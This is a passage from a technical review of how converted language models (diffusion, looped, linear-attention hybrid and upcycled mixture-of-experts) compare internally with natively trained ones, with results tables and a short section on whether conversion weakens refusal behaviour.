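Some other findings from Dream do hold for LLaDA. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on both diffusion models and on two autoregressive ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. A standard check on a sparse autoencoder is to replace the residual stream at some layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure the change in the model's prediction loss. The loss normally rises because the reconstruction is imperfect, but it fell in early layers of Dream when few features were active. The same happened in LLaDA, while the effect was absent or much weaker in the autoregressive models. The cause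 is unclear, but Dream can't simply have inherited the effect from Qwen2.5.

Some of Dream's behaviour also resembles LLaDA's more than Qwen2.5's. In tests by Ye and colleagues, Dream solved 81% of Sudoku puzzles, LLaDA 46% and Qwen2.5 21%. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, Dream scored 16.0, LLaDA 13.2 and Qwen2.5 6.2.

Countdown is also one of four tasks in a study of how conversion changes a model's circuits, the sets of connections between components that matter most for a task. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared Dream with Qwen2.5, and an earlier converted model, DiffuLLaMA, with its source, Llama-2-7B. They took prompts that both models in a pair answered correctly and altered each prompt so that the right answer changed. For each model, they then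 estimated how much every connection contributed to the difference in output and listed the 1,000 that contributed most. The overlap in the table is the number of connections on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The centre is the average layer, weighted by contribution.

| Task | Answer depends on | Overlap, Qwen2.5 and Dream | Centre, Qwen2.5 → Dream | Centre, Llama-2 → DiffuLLaMA |
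|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the object? | Earlier text | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Name a later year | Earlier text | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | The whole expression | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Fill in a missing phrase | Text on both sides | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.193 means that Qwen2.5 and Dream share about 320 of their 1,000 connections, and 0.008 means that they share about 16. Removing the 320 or so shared connections cut accuracy on the first task to 28.1%, while removing the same number of other connections at random left it at 92.4%.

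Kong and colleagues conclude that a converted model keeps its source's circuits for tasks that suit left-to-right reading and reorganises them for tasks that don't. The shift towards early layers supports this well, since it appears in both families and is much larger on the two tasks that need the whole text. The overlaps support it less well, because Dream shares more connections with Qwen2.5 on the missing-phrase task than on the first task. Even where connections survive, their roles can change. On the first task, a few attention heads in Qwen2.5 strongly favour a particular person's name, but in Dream the evidence is spread over more components and the most important ones are less clearly about names. A researcher looking for Qwen2.5's name heads in Dream might well find the right connections but misdescribe what they do.

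This is compatible with the close match that Goel and colleagues found, because the average change in each layer is weak evidence of which layers determine a particular answer. But it does mean that Dream computes like Qwen2.5 only on some tasks. It is still unknown whether Dream's new circuits resemble native ones, because Kong and colleagues did not trace circuits in LLaDA. LLaDA's early layers change the residual stream so little that it is not clear its Countdown circuit would also be centred there.

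### A conversion that preserves the source's representations on purpose

Dream's training merely allowed it to stay close to Qwen2.5. Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, made closeness part of the objective. They start with two copies of a Qwen3 model. One is frozen and reads the complete text from left to right. The other reads the masked text in both directions and learns to fill the gaps, with the loss

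L = denoising loss + λ × average of (1 − cos(h, h*)),

where h is the learning copy's state at some layer and position, h* is the frozen copy's state at the same place, and λ is 10. The average covers every layer and every position.

The alignment term increased the share of HumanEval coding problems that the converted model solved in at least one of ten attempts. After 200,000 training steps, the share was 31.0% with the term and 24.9% without it for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and 40.5% and 31.1% for one with 1.7 billion. Peng and colleagues also report that training on a subset of 0.8 billion tokens could beat training on the full 50 billion for the same number of steps. They take the results to suggest that linguistic representations do not depend on the order in which a model generates text, so conversion only has to teach a new way of decoding.

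The experiments support a weaker claim, that representations learned by predicting the next token are good enough for denoising and speed up learning it. They can't show that diffusion training would arrive at those representations unaided, because the loss forces the model to match them. LLaDA's plateau suggests, if anything, that it might not. The alignment term may also help because the frozen copy has already read the missing token at a masked position, so matching its state gives the learning copy extra information about that token. The evidence consists of coding scores, which could improve without the representations being universal in any interesting sense.

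A model converted in this way should be an unusually good proxy for its source, but for the same reason it is poor evidence of how native diffusion models are organised internally. Peng and colleagues trained a diffusion model from scratch as a baseline. Comparing its layers with those of the converted models would be more informative about native organisation than the difference in their coding scores.

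### How looped models work

Looping some of its layers gives a model more computation without more weights. Many designs have a prelude of a few layers that run once, a recurrent block that repeats, and a coda of final layers that produce the prediction. For input x and r loops,

e = prelude(x), sᵢ = block(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r, and output = coda(sᵣ),

where s₀ is random noise. Giving the block a fresh copy of e on every loop is known as input injection. To convert TinyLlama, which has 22 layers, McLeish and colleagues used the first four as the prelude, discarded the next six, looped the following eight and kept the last four as the coda. They also added a linear layer that combines e with the current state. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, describes a similar conversion of a small Qwen2.5 model and considers the injection essential.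 Without it, repeated passes soon produce states unlike any that the pretrained layers met in their original training.

Repeating a function can lead to a fixed point, a value that the function returns unchanged. Repeatedly halving a number and adding 1 approaches 2 from any starting point, whereas repeatedly adding 1 never settles. When a looped model reaches a fixed point, another pass through the block returns the same state. The state still changes from layer to layer inside the block, but it goes through the same sequence on every loop. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) prove that once the block's output stops changing between loops, the output of every layer in it does too. They also prove a bound on how much a layer's attention pattern can change between loops, and this bound shrinks as the state settles.

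### Stages of inference

Ordinary transformers tend to divide their work by depth. Roughly, early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers hold the representations most useful for tasks such as classification, and late layers refine the next-token prediction. Researchers call these stages of inference. Blayney and colleagues tested whether looped models have them, mainly using a mixing score. For each position i, they divide the entropy of its attention over the i tokens it can attend to by log i, the maximum possible entropy. The score is the average of these values. It is 0 if every position attends to a single token and 1 if attention is perfectly even.

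A model's profile is this score plotted against depth. The last column below shows the correlation between a looped model's profile, averaged over loops, and an ordinary model's.

| Model | Origin | Input injection | Normalises the residual stream | Reaches a fixed point | Correlation (compared with) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Converted | Yes | No | Yes | 0.89 (Llama 3.2 1B, its source) |
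| Parcae 770M | Native | Yes | No | Yes | 0.81 (Parcae trained with one loop) |
| Ouro 1.4B | Native | No | After each loop | No | 0.47 (Llama 3.2 1B) |
| Huginn | Native | Yes | In every layer | Yes | −0.24 (Llama 3.2 1B) |

The retrofitted Llama inherits its stages from its source model. Its prelude and coda handle the beginning and end, and the recurrent block repeats the middle on every loop. Natively trained looped models often develop similar stages. Parcae's stages resemble those of a non-looped model of the same design, and Ouro's moderately resemble Llama's, although neither model began as a non-looped one. Blayney and colleagues also trained some small looped models from random weights, always with four loops and a loss only on the final output, so training did not reward the earlier loops for behaving like a complete model. These models also developed repeating stages.

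The correlations are not a fair measure of the effect of origin, because the experimenters compared the retrofit with its own parent and Parcae with a close relative, but had to compare Ouro and Huginn with a model from a different family. This difference in comparison models probably explains some of the gap between 0.89 and 0.47.

Huginn is an exception, which Blayney and colleagues attribute to normalisation. In many transformers, a few activations grow far larger than the rest, and earlier work links these massive activations to the changes in attention that mark the stages. Huginn rescales its residual stream in every layer, which stops these activations from growing. To test this explanation, Blayney and colleagues switched off the step that produces massive activations in the retrofitted Llama, the feed-forward step in its second layer. The model's stages then stopped resembling those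 of an ordinary model. This is fairly good evidence, although removing a whole feed-forward step could also disturb the model in other ways.

The effects of a change made during training can persist through further training, as they do in the larger Ouro model. Its developers built Ouro 2.6B partway through training by duplicating the 24 layers of the 1.4B version, then trained it further. Each half of its 48-layer block still goes through a full set of Llama-like stages. Ouro 2.6B is usually described as a native looped model, which is true of its looping, but its extra depth was retrofitted.

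### Why Ouro drifts

Ouro trained with four loops. Within that range its attention patterns are similar from one loop to the next, but beyond it they drift steadily and its stages change shape. The retrofitted Llama's stages stay constant for as many loops as the experimenters ran. To explain the difference, Blayney and colleagues write one pass through the block as

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B e + (nonlinear part),

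where x is the state, e is the injected input, and A and B are matrices. If the nonlinear part is left out, the state settles only if the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. It plays the same role as the halving in the example above. Without input injection, the residual stream carries the old state forward in full, so A is the identity matrix, its spectral radius is exactly 1, and nothing damps the accumulated updates.

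The trained retrofits satisfy the condition comfortably, with spectral radii of 0.48 for Llama, 0.45 for TinyLlama and 0.52 for OLMo-2. At 0.48, the linear part alone would shrink a disturbance to about 0.3% of its original size over eight loops. The condition ignores the nonlinear part, so it doesn't guarantee that the full model settles. The analysis also doesn't apply to Ouro or Huginn, because they normalise the residual stream.

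Two experiments suggest that design matters more than origin. In the first, Blayney and colleagues ran untrained 12-layer models with random weights, which can't have inherited anything. Every design without input injection was unstable. Most designs with it settled, but Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps was unstable even with input injection. In the second, they trained several versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model from scratch, replacing A with a single number ρ set between 0.25 and 1. All the versions had input injection and trained with at most 16 loops. When run for up to 128 loops, the model with ρ = 0.25 kept its stages and its accuracy at predicting text. With ρ = 1, the residual stream kept growing, predictions got worse outside the trained range, and the stages drifted much as Ouro's do.

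### What the retrofit would have predicted

The retrofitted Llama's internal organisation only partly predicts that of native looped models. Its loop settles into a fixed cycle, as it does in Parcae and Huginn but not in Ouro. On every loop, it goes through stages like those of an ordinary model, which is also true of Parcae, partly true of Ouro and false of Huginn. These stages survive extra loops in the retrofitted Llama, but not in Ouro.

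The team might also have made a mistake with the logit lens. In the retrofitted Llama, the coda finishes turning the state into a prediction, and it runs only once. Ouro has no coda, so each loop ends close to a prediction, which the early layers of the next loop partly undo. Logit-lens accuracy therefore falls and then recovers within each later loop. A rule that deeper layers give more reliable readings would fail in Ouro.

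The native model's normalisation, lack of input injection or lack of a coda could plausibly explain each of these misses. Parcae is the native model most like the retrofit in these respects, and the retrofit predicts it best. With three native models this is only suggestive, but the experiments on normalisation and stability suggest the same.

Whether a model was retrofitted or natively trained still matters indirectly, because a retrofitted model tends to inherit its source's design along with its weights. McLeish and colleagues based their recipe on Huginn's, but cut the normalisations in each layer from four to two to match the models they were converting. If they had kept all four, the pretrained layers would have received inputs on a scale they were not trained on. Retrofitting will therefore mostly produce looped models that resemble existing models, and rarely one designed like Huginn.

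McLeish and colleagues trained two looped models with the same arrangement of layers, one from Llama's layers and one from random weights. Measuring the mixing profiles of both would show much more directly what the inherited weights contribute. McLeish and colleagues also mention a converted OLMo model without input injection. If drift depends on design rather than inherited weights, that model should drift as Ouro does.

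### Tool calling in native and retrofitted loops

In *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) compared the behaviour of both kinds of looped model. Tool calling means writing a structured request to an outside program, such as a calendar or a calculator. They fine-tuned looped and ordinary models on the same examples and tested them on BFCL, a benchmark that includes single-call tasks and tasks that need several independent calls.

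| Model after fine-tuning | Single call | Several calls to one tool | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 59.2% | 14.5% | 39.1% |
| OLMo-2-1B, retrofitted | 55.0% | 26.5% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.8% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, retrofitted | 43.5% | 31.0% | 32.9% |
| Ouro 1.4B, native | 91.8% | 67.5% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.0% | 3.0% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.2% | 69.0% | 78.4% |

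In both retrofits, looping roughly doubled accuracy on tasks with several calls to one tool, but helped very little when the model also had to choose among tools. Ouro far outscores Qwen3-1.7B on the same tasks, but Qwen3-1.7B's 3% score is probably due more to its fine-tuning than to its lack of loops, since its publicly released instruction-tuned version scores 83.5%. Llama-3.2-3B, which has no loops and is about twice Ouro's size, scores slightly higher than Ouro on these tasks.

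Changing the number of loops while keeping the weights fixed avoids having to choose a baseline. Popescu and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose with more loops and then levelled off in both native and retrofitted models, so studying a retrofit would have led to the right prediction about this trend in native models. But some of the rise is expected in any model trained with many loops and made to answer after one, so it doesn't prove that a looped model beats an ordinary one.

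The retrofits would have been a poor guide to how well native models perform. On NESTful, a benchmark where later calls need the results of earlier ones, fine-tuned Ouro 1.4B completed 19% of tasks and Ouro 2.6B completed 37%, while the retrofitted Llama remained far behind. Popescu and colleagues suggest that looping may work better when it shapes a model's representations from the start of pretraining. However, the retrofits come from weak parent models with about a billion parameters, while Ouro was pretrained on about 7.7 trillion tokens. No version of Ouro was trained in the same way without loops, so its high scores could come more from its data than from native looping.

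## New components that a converted model does not use

The converted diffusion and looped models kept much of their source's organisation, but they also relied on what conversion had changed. Some models converted to linear attention do not rely on their new linear-attention component. They have one in every layer and score close to their source on standard benchmarks, but their performance barely drops when experimenters switch the component off.

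### Softmax, sliding-window and linear attention

An attention step computes a query q, a key k and a value v for every token. Softmax attention compares the current query with each key so far and takes a weighted average of the values. If queries and keys have length d, the output at position t is

oₜ = Σ exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√d) vᵢ / Σ exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√d), summed over all i up to t.

Sliding-window attention uses the same formula but sums over only the most recent tokens, often just 64 of them.

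Linear attention replaces exp(q·k/√d) with φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a feature map, a simple function that the model usually learns during conversion. The query then comes out of the sums:

oₜ = φ(qₜ)ᵀSₜ / φ(qₜ)ᵀzₜ, where Sₜ = Σ φ(kᵢ)vᵢᵀ and zₜ = Σ φ(kᵢ).

Sₜ and zₜ are running totals that take up the same amount of memory however long the text gets. The result is approximate, because no feature map of finite size reproduces the exponential exactly.

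Some conversions use both sliding-window attention and linear attention in every layer. The window covers recent tokens, linear attention covers everything older, and the layer adds their outputs with weights a and b. The first stage of conversion trains the feature map until the new attention output matches the original. The second fine-tunes the model on ordinary text, often with low-rank adapters, to recover performance lost in the swap.

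### A linear component that does almost nothing

Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, examined LoLCATs, a leading method of this kind. They re-implemented it for Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, and also used its developers' released checkpoint for Llama3.1-8B. They then set the output of one component or the other to zero and ran six benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy, for which random guessing would give about 33.

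| Attention in use | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | Llama3.1-8B (released checkpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax | 68.26 | 71.32 | 73.01 |
| Window and linear | 65.48 | 67.55 | 71.08 |
| Window only | 65.56 | 66.08 | 71.45 |
| Linear only | 34.78 | 33.55 | 33.96 |
| None | 34.40 | 34.17 | 33.93 |

Removing linear attention slightly raised the average score in two of the three models. In Llama3-8B, it lowered the average by 1.5 points, and about three-quarters of that drop came from one benchmark, HellaSwag. Some gains and losses also partly offset each other in the averages. In the released checkpoint, removal lowered the MMLU score by 3.3 points but raised the score by 4.0 on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning about single sentences.

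The "linear only" row is weaker evidence than the two rows above it, even though it looks the most damning, because a component could be useless alone and still supply a correction that the window needs. The important result is that the window does about as well without the linear component.

The problem probably extends beyond LoLCATs. *Liger* (2025) describes a conversion that combines a 64-token window with a gated form of linear attention, at fixed equal weights. According to Benfeghoul and colleagues, the paper's own ablations show that the window alone performs about as well as both parts together.

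Conversions that replace whole layers and leave full softmax attention in the rest are a different case. Raje and colleagues tested 256-token windows instead of linear attention in the converted layers of Qwen3-4B. Retrieval accuracy on 32,000-token texts was 1% or less with the windows, compared with almost 100% with linear attention. This suggests that the converted model does use its linear layers, although the comparison favors linear attention because the model was not distilled to adapt to the windows.

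### Why the training objective permits the bypass

Let y be the output of the original attention, s the window's output and ℓ the linear component's. LoLCATs trains the feature map to minimise

‖y − (a·s + b·ℓ)‖².

The ideal ℓ is therefore (y − a·s)/b, the remainder after subtracting the window's contribution, scaled by 1/b. The loss does not reward the linear component for behaving like attention on its own, and if the remainder is small or hard to learn, the loss is low without the linear component.

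Benfeghoul and colleagues tested this by changing only the training objective. They ran the first stage on Mistral-7B and then evaluated the model with linear attention alone. The average score was 35.41 when training had matched the combined output, barely above the 34.40 for no attention. It was 47.23 when linear attention had to match the original output by itself, and 46.94 when it had to match the original attention weights. But the objective may not be the whole explanation, because Llama3-8B scored only 38.22 when linear attention had to match the original output by itself. Linear attention was therefore hard to train in that model even without window attention.

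Native training can produce the reverse imbalance. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models with two softmax layers and two modern linear attention layers to copy five digits across a gap. The linear layers were the first to learn to retrieve the digits. This reduced the prediction error, which weakened the training signal for the softmax layers to learn retrieval too. When the researchers froze the linear layers partway through training, retrieval in the softmax layers improved sharply, and their gradients grew to about ten times those in a run without freezing.

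Shen and colleagues did not study conversions, but their reasoning fits the bypass well. Softmax attention is already trained when conversion begins, so the model relies on it before the linear component starts to learn. If that is right, the order in which components learn has a lasting effect on what each one does, and the order in conversion is the opposite of that in native training.

A converted model that keeps no softmax attention cannot rely on it in place of the new components, but some of those components can still go unused. Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Mamba*, converted the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model into a form of Mamba, a recurrent design closely related to linear attention. The converted model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 14.01, compared with 13.86 for the original. The researchers initialised the decay gates, which control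 how fast the running total fades, so that they had no effect at first. In the paper's first version, a coding error kept the gates from training properly, and the researchers had to rerun every experiment.

### Restoring the linear component

Benfeghoul and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest trains linear attention by itself and adds the window only when the model is in use. The second starts the same way, then briefly fine-tunes linear attention and the window together. The third, scheduled dropout, switches the window off at random during fine-tuning. The window is off 90% of the time in the first pass through the data, 75% in the second and 50% after that, so the model has to use linear attention to predict text for much of its training.

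| Method | Mistral-7B, both parts | Mistral-7B, window only | Llama3-8B, both parts | Llama3-8B, window only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoLCATs | 65.48 | 65.56 | 67.55 | 66.08 |
| Window added at use | 66.02 | 61.66 | 67.91 | 61.83 |
| Linear first, then both (one pass) | 65.85 | 65.09 | 68.99 | 66.02 |
| Scheduled dropout (one pass) | 66.15 | 62.39 | 68.12 | 62.65 |

With scheduled dropout, removing linear attention lowers Mistral-7B's score by 3.8 points instead of leaving it unchanged. But window attention alone still provides 88% of what attention adds to Mistral-7B's score, and 84% for Llama3-8B.

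The effect also fades with more fine-tuning. Under the second remedy, linear attention's contribution in Llama3-8B shrank from 3.0 points after one pass to 1.7 after five. Benfeghoul and colleagues therefore recommend stopping fine-tuning early.

The scores with both parts active differ by less than 1.5 points across all four methods, so a reader could not tell from those scores alone which models had a working linear component.

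### How native hybrids divide the work

Native hybrids seem to use both components. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed each component in turn from two small native hybrids. Falcon-H1-0.5B is the closer counterpart to the models converted with LoLCATs because every layer runs softmax attention and Mamba-2 side by side. Removing Mamba-2 raised its perplexity from 5.6 to 295, while removing attention raised it only to 17.7. Either removal reduced its MMLU accuracy from 57% to about 23%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

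Falcon-H1 isn't a matched comparison, because it is much smaller than the converted models and uses a different recurrent component. But its attention can reach the whole text, not just the last 64 tokens as in the converted models. It therefore had a better alternative to its recurrent component than they did, and it still came to depend on that component.

*Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) finds that removing softmax attention from Qwen3.5, another native hybrid, does more harm to answering questions that require retrieval, while removing the recurrent layers does more harm to ordinary text prediction.

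Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) report in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that linear attention also contributes to retrieval. They gave Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, a softmax layer retrieves the answer, but the three linear-attention layers just before it determine which entry it retrieves. When they inserted the output of those three layers from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another, the model answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases.

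This mechanism may be fairly general among native hybrids. Zeng and colleagues replaced the corresponding layers of Granite 4.0-1B with those of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a separately trained model with a different recurrent design. They fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' activations, without changing either model's weights. Accuracy with the swapped layers was 92%, compared with 1% with the layers missing and 24% with a simple linear map in their place. Swaps between larger models worked less well in one direction.

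These results are hard to reconcile with those of Shen and colleagues, who found that the softmax layers in their models mostly failed to learn retrieval. The difference may come from scale or data. Shen and colleagues analyzed models with 3.6 million parameters, and the softmax layers did more of the retrieval when more of the training examples had long gaps.

### Testing a component before interpreting it

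Suppose a team wants to know how linear attention stores information about harmful requests, and studies Mistral-7B converted with LoLCATs. The running total Sₜ accumulates keys and values even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. A probe trained on Sₜ might well detect harmful requests, and the benchmark scores would not reveal that this information has almost no influence on what the model writes. The team would then have learned little about native models that rely on linear attention.

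Switching the component off before trying to interpret it would be an easy way to check whether the model uses it. If performance does not change on tasks that ought to need the component, it is probably not worth interpreting. But short prompts can't test linear attention in Benfeghoul and colleagues' set-up, because it receives only tokens outside the 64-token window. In every model they trained with one of their remedies, the WinoGrande score is identical with and without linear attention, presumably because the benchmark's sentences fit inside the window.

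A large drop in performance after removing a component doesn't show what the component does. Borobia and colleagues found that removing all 18 linear-attention layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B reduced its average benchmark score to 0.202, while removing 18 random layers reduced it to 0.199. Each removal also took out the layer's feed-forward network, so the damage was not specific to attention.

Random controls can also mislead when one trial dominates the average. Removing the six softmax layers raised perplexity to 625. Removing six random layers raised it to about 350 on average in four of the five trials, but the fifth happened to include the model's first layer and brought the overall average to 41,154. Comparing 625 with that overall average makes softmax attention look unusually dispensable, even though removing the softmax layers did more damage than the other four trials did on average.

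The opposite mistake is to conclude that a component is unused because removing it doesn't change accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues removed the three layers that select the entry in Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy on their main test stayed at 100%. The softmax layer that normally finds the answer put only 6% of its attention on the right entry, down from 83%, but later layers compensated. Benfeghoul and colleagues' test is less vulnerable to this problem because they removed linear attention from every layer at once. No other linear layer could compensate, although the window still could. Inserting the linear component's output from a different prompt, as Zeng and colleagues did, would test whether the linear component affects answers when both components are running.

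### A mechanism that survives conversion

Conversion can also preserve a mechanism, especially if the experimenters find it first and protect it. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) studied attention heads that retrieve information from earlier text. Some of these heads gather each entry of a list into a single token, and others search those tokens for the entry that matches the question. They looked for these heads in Llama-3.2-1B by switching off each of its 512 heads in turn and measuring how much accuracy fell on a synthetic look-up task. They kept the heads whose removal reduced accuracy most, replaced the rest with recurrent ones, and distilled the original model into the resulting hybrid.

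| Attention heads kept | Knowledge tasks, share of source's score | Retrieval-heavy tasks, share of source's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101% | 49% |
| 5 | 100% | 88% |
| 10 | 101% | 95% |
| 20 | 102% | 96% |

To check that the kept heads still did the same job, Bick and colleagues repeated the ablations on the converted model with 20 of them. They counted a head as crucial for retrieval if removing it alone lowered accuracy below 70%. Eleven of the 20 kept heads were crucial, compared with only five of the 492 recurrent heads. The other nine kept heads may back each other up or may have become less important.

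This is good evidence that the mechanism carried over from the source model to the converted one, at least in models of this size. But the experimenters copied the heads' weights and used the same look-up task to select the heads and later to test them. More complicated retrieval might depend on heads that the task misses. Bick and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that retrieval concentrates in attention heads in pretrained hybrids, so the broad division of labour probably holds for native models too. The locations of particular heads may differ, however, because conversion fixed them in advance.

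Which parts a conversion keeps can matter as much as how many it keeps. Bick and colleagues kept four whole, evenly spaced attention layers of Llama-3.2-1B, and the converted model retained 89% to 98% of the source's retrieval score, depending on which four they chose. Knowledge scores hardly changed. Two converted models with the same architecture and similar knowledge scores might therefore differ in the mechanism a researcher wants to study.

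### What conversion does to refusal

Conversion often uses text that resembles pretraining data. Chen and colleagues converted Qwen3 models with educational web pages, and they acknowledge that this may weaken the instruction following and alignment the models gained in post-training. They say all existing methods for distilling models into hybrids share this weakness, and they leave open how to repair it efficiently.

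Their concern is plausible. The main distillation stage trains the converted model to match the source's next-token probabilities on web text, which contains few requests to an assistant. Errors in how the model handles such requests therefore add little to the loss. But the converted model starts with the source's feed-forward layers, which could preserve much of what supports refusal.

The papers by Chen, Raje and Benfeghoul and their colleagues do not report refusal rates before and after conversion, so the size of any loss in refusal is unknown. Conversion can badly damage other abilities. Raje and colleagues found that Chen and colleagues' converted version of Qwen3-4B solved 15% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 92% for the original. This is only indirect evidence about alignment, because Raje and colleagues attribute such failures mainly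 to errors that accumulate over long outputs.

A team that uses a converted hybrid for safety work should therefore run its refusal prompts on the source model as well. If the converted model refuses less, the most likely cause is the conversion data, and the result would provide little evidence about native hybrids that went through post-training in their final architecture. If both models refuse equally often, the conversion has preserved the refusal behaviour, but the team would still need to check whether the linear component contributes to it.

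## Expert specialisation in upcycled and native mixture-of-experts models

An upcycled mixture-of-experts model usually starts with experts that are copies of one network, so its router's choice between them initially makes no difference. Whether the experts later specialise depends on the training recipe and on how long training continues. Before testing whether a few experts in an upcycled model handle refusal, researchers therefore need to measure how far the copies have diverged.

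### Why routing means nothing at the start

In the most common design, the router multiplies a token's vector x by a weight matrix to get one score for each expert. It keeps the k highest scores and applies a softmax, which turns them into weights that add up to 1. If gᵢ(x) is the weight of expert i, the layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts.

In plain upcycling, every expert is a copy of the dense model's feed-forward network E, so

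y = Σ gᵢ(x) E(x) = E(x) Σ gᵢ(x) = E(x).

The model gives the same output as the dense one whichever experts the router chooses, even if the router picks them at random or sends every token to the same two.

Routing statistics can make experts look specialised even when they all compute the same thing. The vectors for program code differ on average from those for Japanese prose, so a router with random weights will probably send them to somewhat different experts. A chart of expert use by domain would then seem to show a code expert.

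The cancellation needs weights that add up to 1 and experts that are whole copies, and some recipes break one of these conditions. If the router applies the softmax to all the scores before picking the top k, the chosen weights add up to less than 1. With eight equally scored experts, picking two would return a quarter of E(x). Shared experts, which run on every token alongside the routed ones, increase the output. In *SPRI*, Shan, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave each upcycled layer a copied shared expert as well as eight routed ones, so plain upcycling started from 2E(x). This doubling probably explains why the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their plain upcycled model and the dense one was 1.64, although the routed experts were almost identical.

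For Marco-MoE, Jiang and colleagues made smaller experts by cutting the dense network into N slices. The dense network adds up its slices at full strength, while a mixture with even weights multiplies each slice's output by 1/N. To compensate, they multiplied each of an expert's three weight matrices by the cube root of N. Routing in a sliced model affects the output from the first training step, because choosing one slice can mean leaving out another.

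### How copies become different

At step zero, the text-prediction loss gives the router of a plainly upcycled model no gradient, because changing the router's weights does not change the output. The experts do receive gradients. For expert i, the gradient is

Σ gᵢ(x) ∇L(x), summed over the tokens that the router sends to it,

where ∇L(x) is the gradient that the dense network would have received from token x. Different experts see different tokens, so the copies drift apart. The router's choices then begin to affect the loss, the router learns from them, and the tokens that each expert sees can become more distinctive.

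*Expert Upcycling* (Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same feedback loop to enlarge a model that is already a mixture of experts. The method duplicates the model's experts partway through training, adds a little noise to the copies' router biases, and uses a balancing method that gives every copy some tokens. The largest experiment went from 32 experts to 64 about two-thirds of the way through training. The enlarged model reached a validation loss of 1.305, compared with 1.308 for a model that had 64 experts from the start and 1.339 for one that kept 32.

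Both 64-expert models processed the same total number of tokens, which is rare in comparisons of retrofitted and native models. They would be a good pair for studying specialisation, since the experts in two models with nearly equal losses could still specialise quite differently.

*Drop-Upcycling* (Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues, 2025) makes the copies differ before training begins. Each hidden unit in a feed-forward network has its own row or column in each of three weight matrices. For each expert separately, the method picks a fraction r of the units at random and replaces their weights with random numbers that have the same mean and standard deviation as the ones removed. With r = 0.5 and two experts per token, about a quarter of the units keep their original weights in both chosen experts. The output no longer equals E(x) at the start of training, so the model loses some of what it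 inherited, but the router has differences between experts to learn from.

The best fraction of units to replace depended on the length of training. In runs of up to 150 billion tokens, replacing 10% or 25% looked promising early on, but replacing half did better by the end. Replacing 75% or more seemed to discard too much of the dense model.

Shan and colleagues tried to get diversity without this loss, because they had only about 6,900 hours of speech to train a translation model. Their shared expert is a copy of the dense network, and each routed expert starts as a very small correction built from one part of that network's weights.

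| Model, Shan and colleagues | Divergence from dense model | Diversity among routed experts | Translation score (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, fine-tuned | 0 | – | 19.66 |
| Plain upcycling | 1.64 | 0.01% | 17.19 |
| Copies with added noise | 1.64 | 2% | 18.36 |
| Partly re-initialised | 4.93 | 99.99% | 18.85 |
| Small corrections (SPRI) | 0.12 | 88.02% | 22.24 |

With so little data, the three older recipes did worse than fine-tuning the dense model. The last row also shows that experts can differ greatly while hardly affecting the output, so a diversity score is a poor measure of how much the model relies on its routed experts.

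### Routing after long training

Nakamura and colleagues also ran the most useful comparison of routing in upcycled and native models. They trained several eight-expert models with the same architecture on 500 billion tokens from the same corpus. Some started from a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters, and one from random weights. They then recorded which experts the routers selected for encyclopedia articles and web text in Japanese and English, and for code.

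They also tried two forms of load balancing, which penalises the router for overusing a few experts. One balances use across the whole model, and the other balances each layer separately. The results for per-layer balancing come from shorter runs of 40 billion tokens.

| Origin of the experts | Average over 12 benchmarks | Routing, whole model balanced | Routing, each layer balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
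| Random weights (native) | 34.5 | Varies by domain | Varies by domain |
| Plain copies | 37.4 | Two experts always chosen, most others little used | Nearly even, except in the last layer |
| Copies, half re-initialised | 40.3 | Varies by domain | Varies by domain |

When the experts were plain copies, the routing pattern mostly reflected the balancing rule. A team would have concluded from one such model that nearly all experts are idle, and from the other that the work is spread evenly. Yet Nakamura and colleagues found no significant difference in loss or benchmark scores between the two models, as one would expect if the copies were still close to interchangeable.

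The partly re-initialised model looked much more like the native one. Here the recipe mattered more than whether the model was upcycled, which is encouraging for using upcycled models as proxies. But the evidence is charts of expert use, and routing by domain does not show that the experts compute different things. The two models could also have sorted text by domain in different layers or to different degrees.

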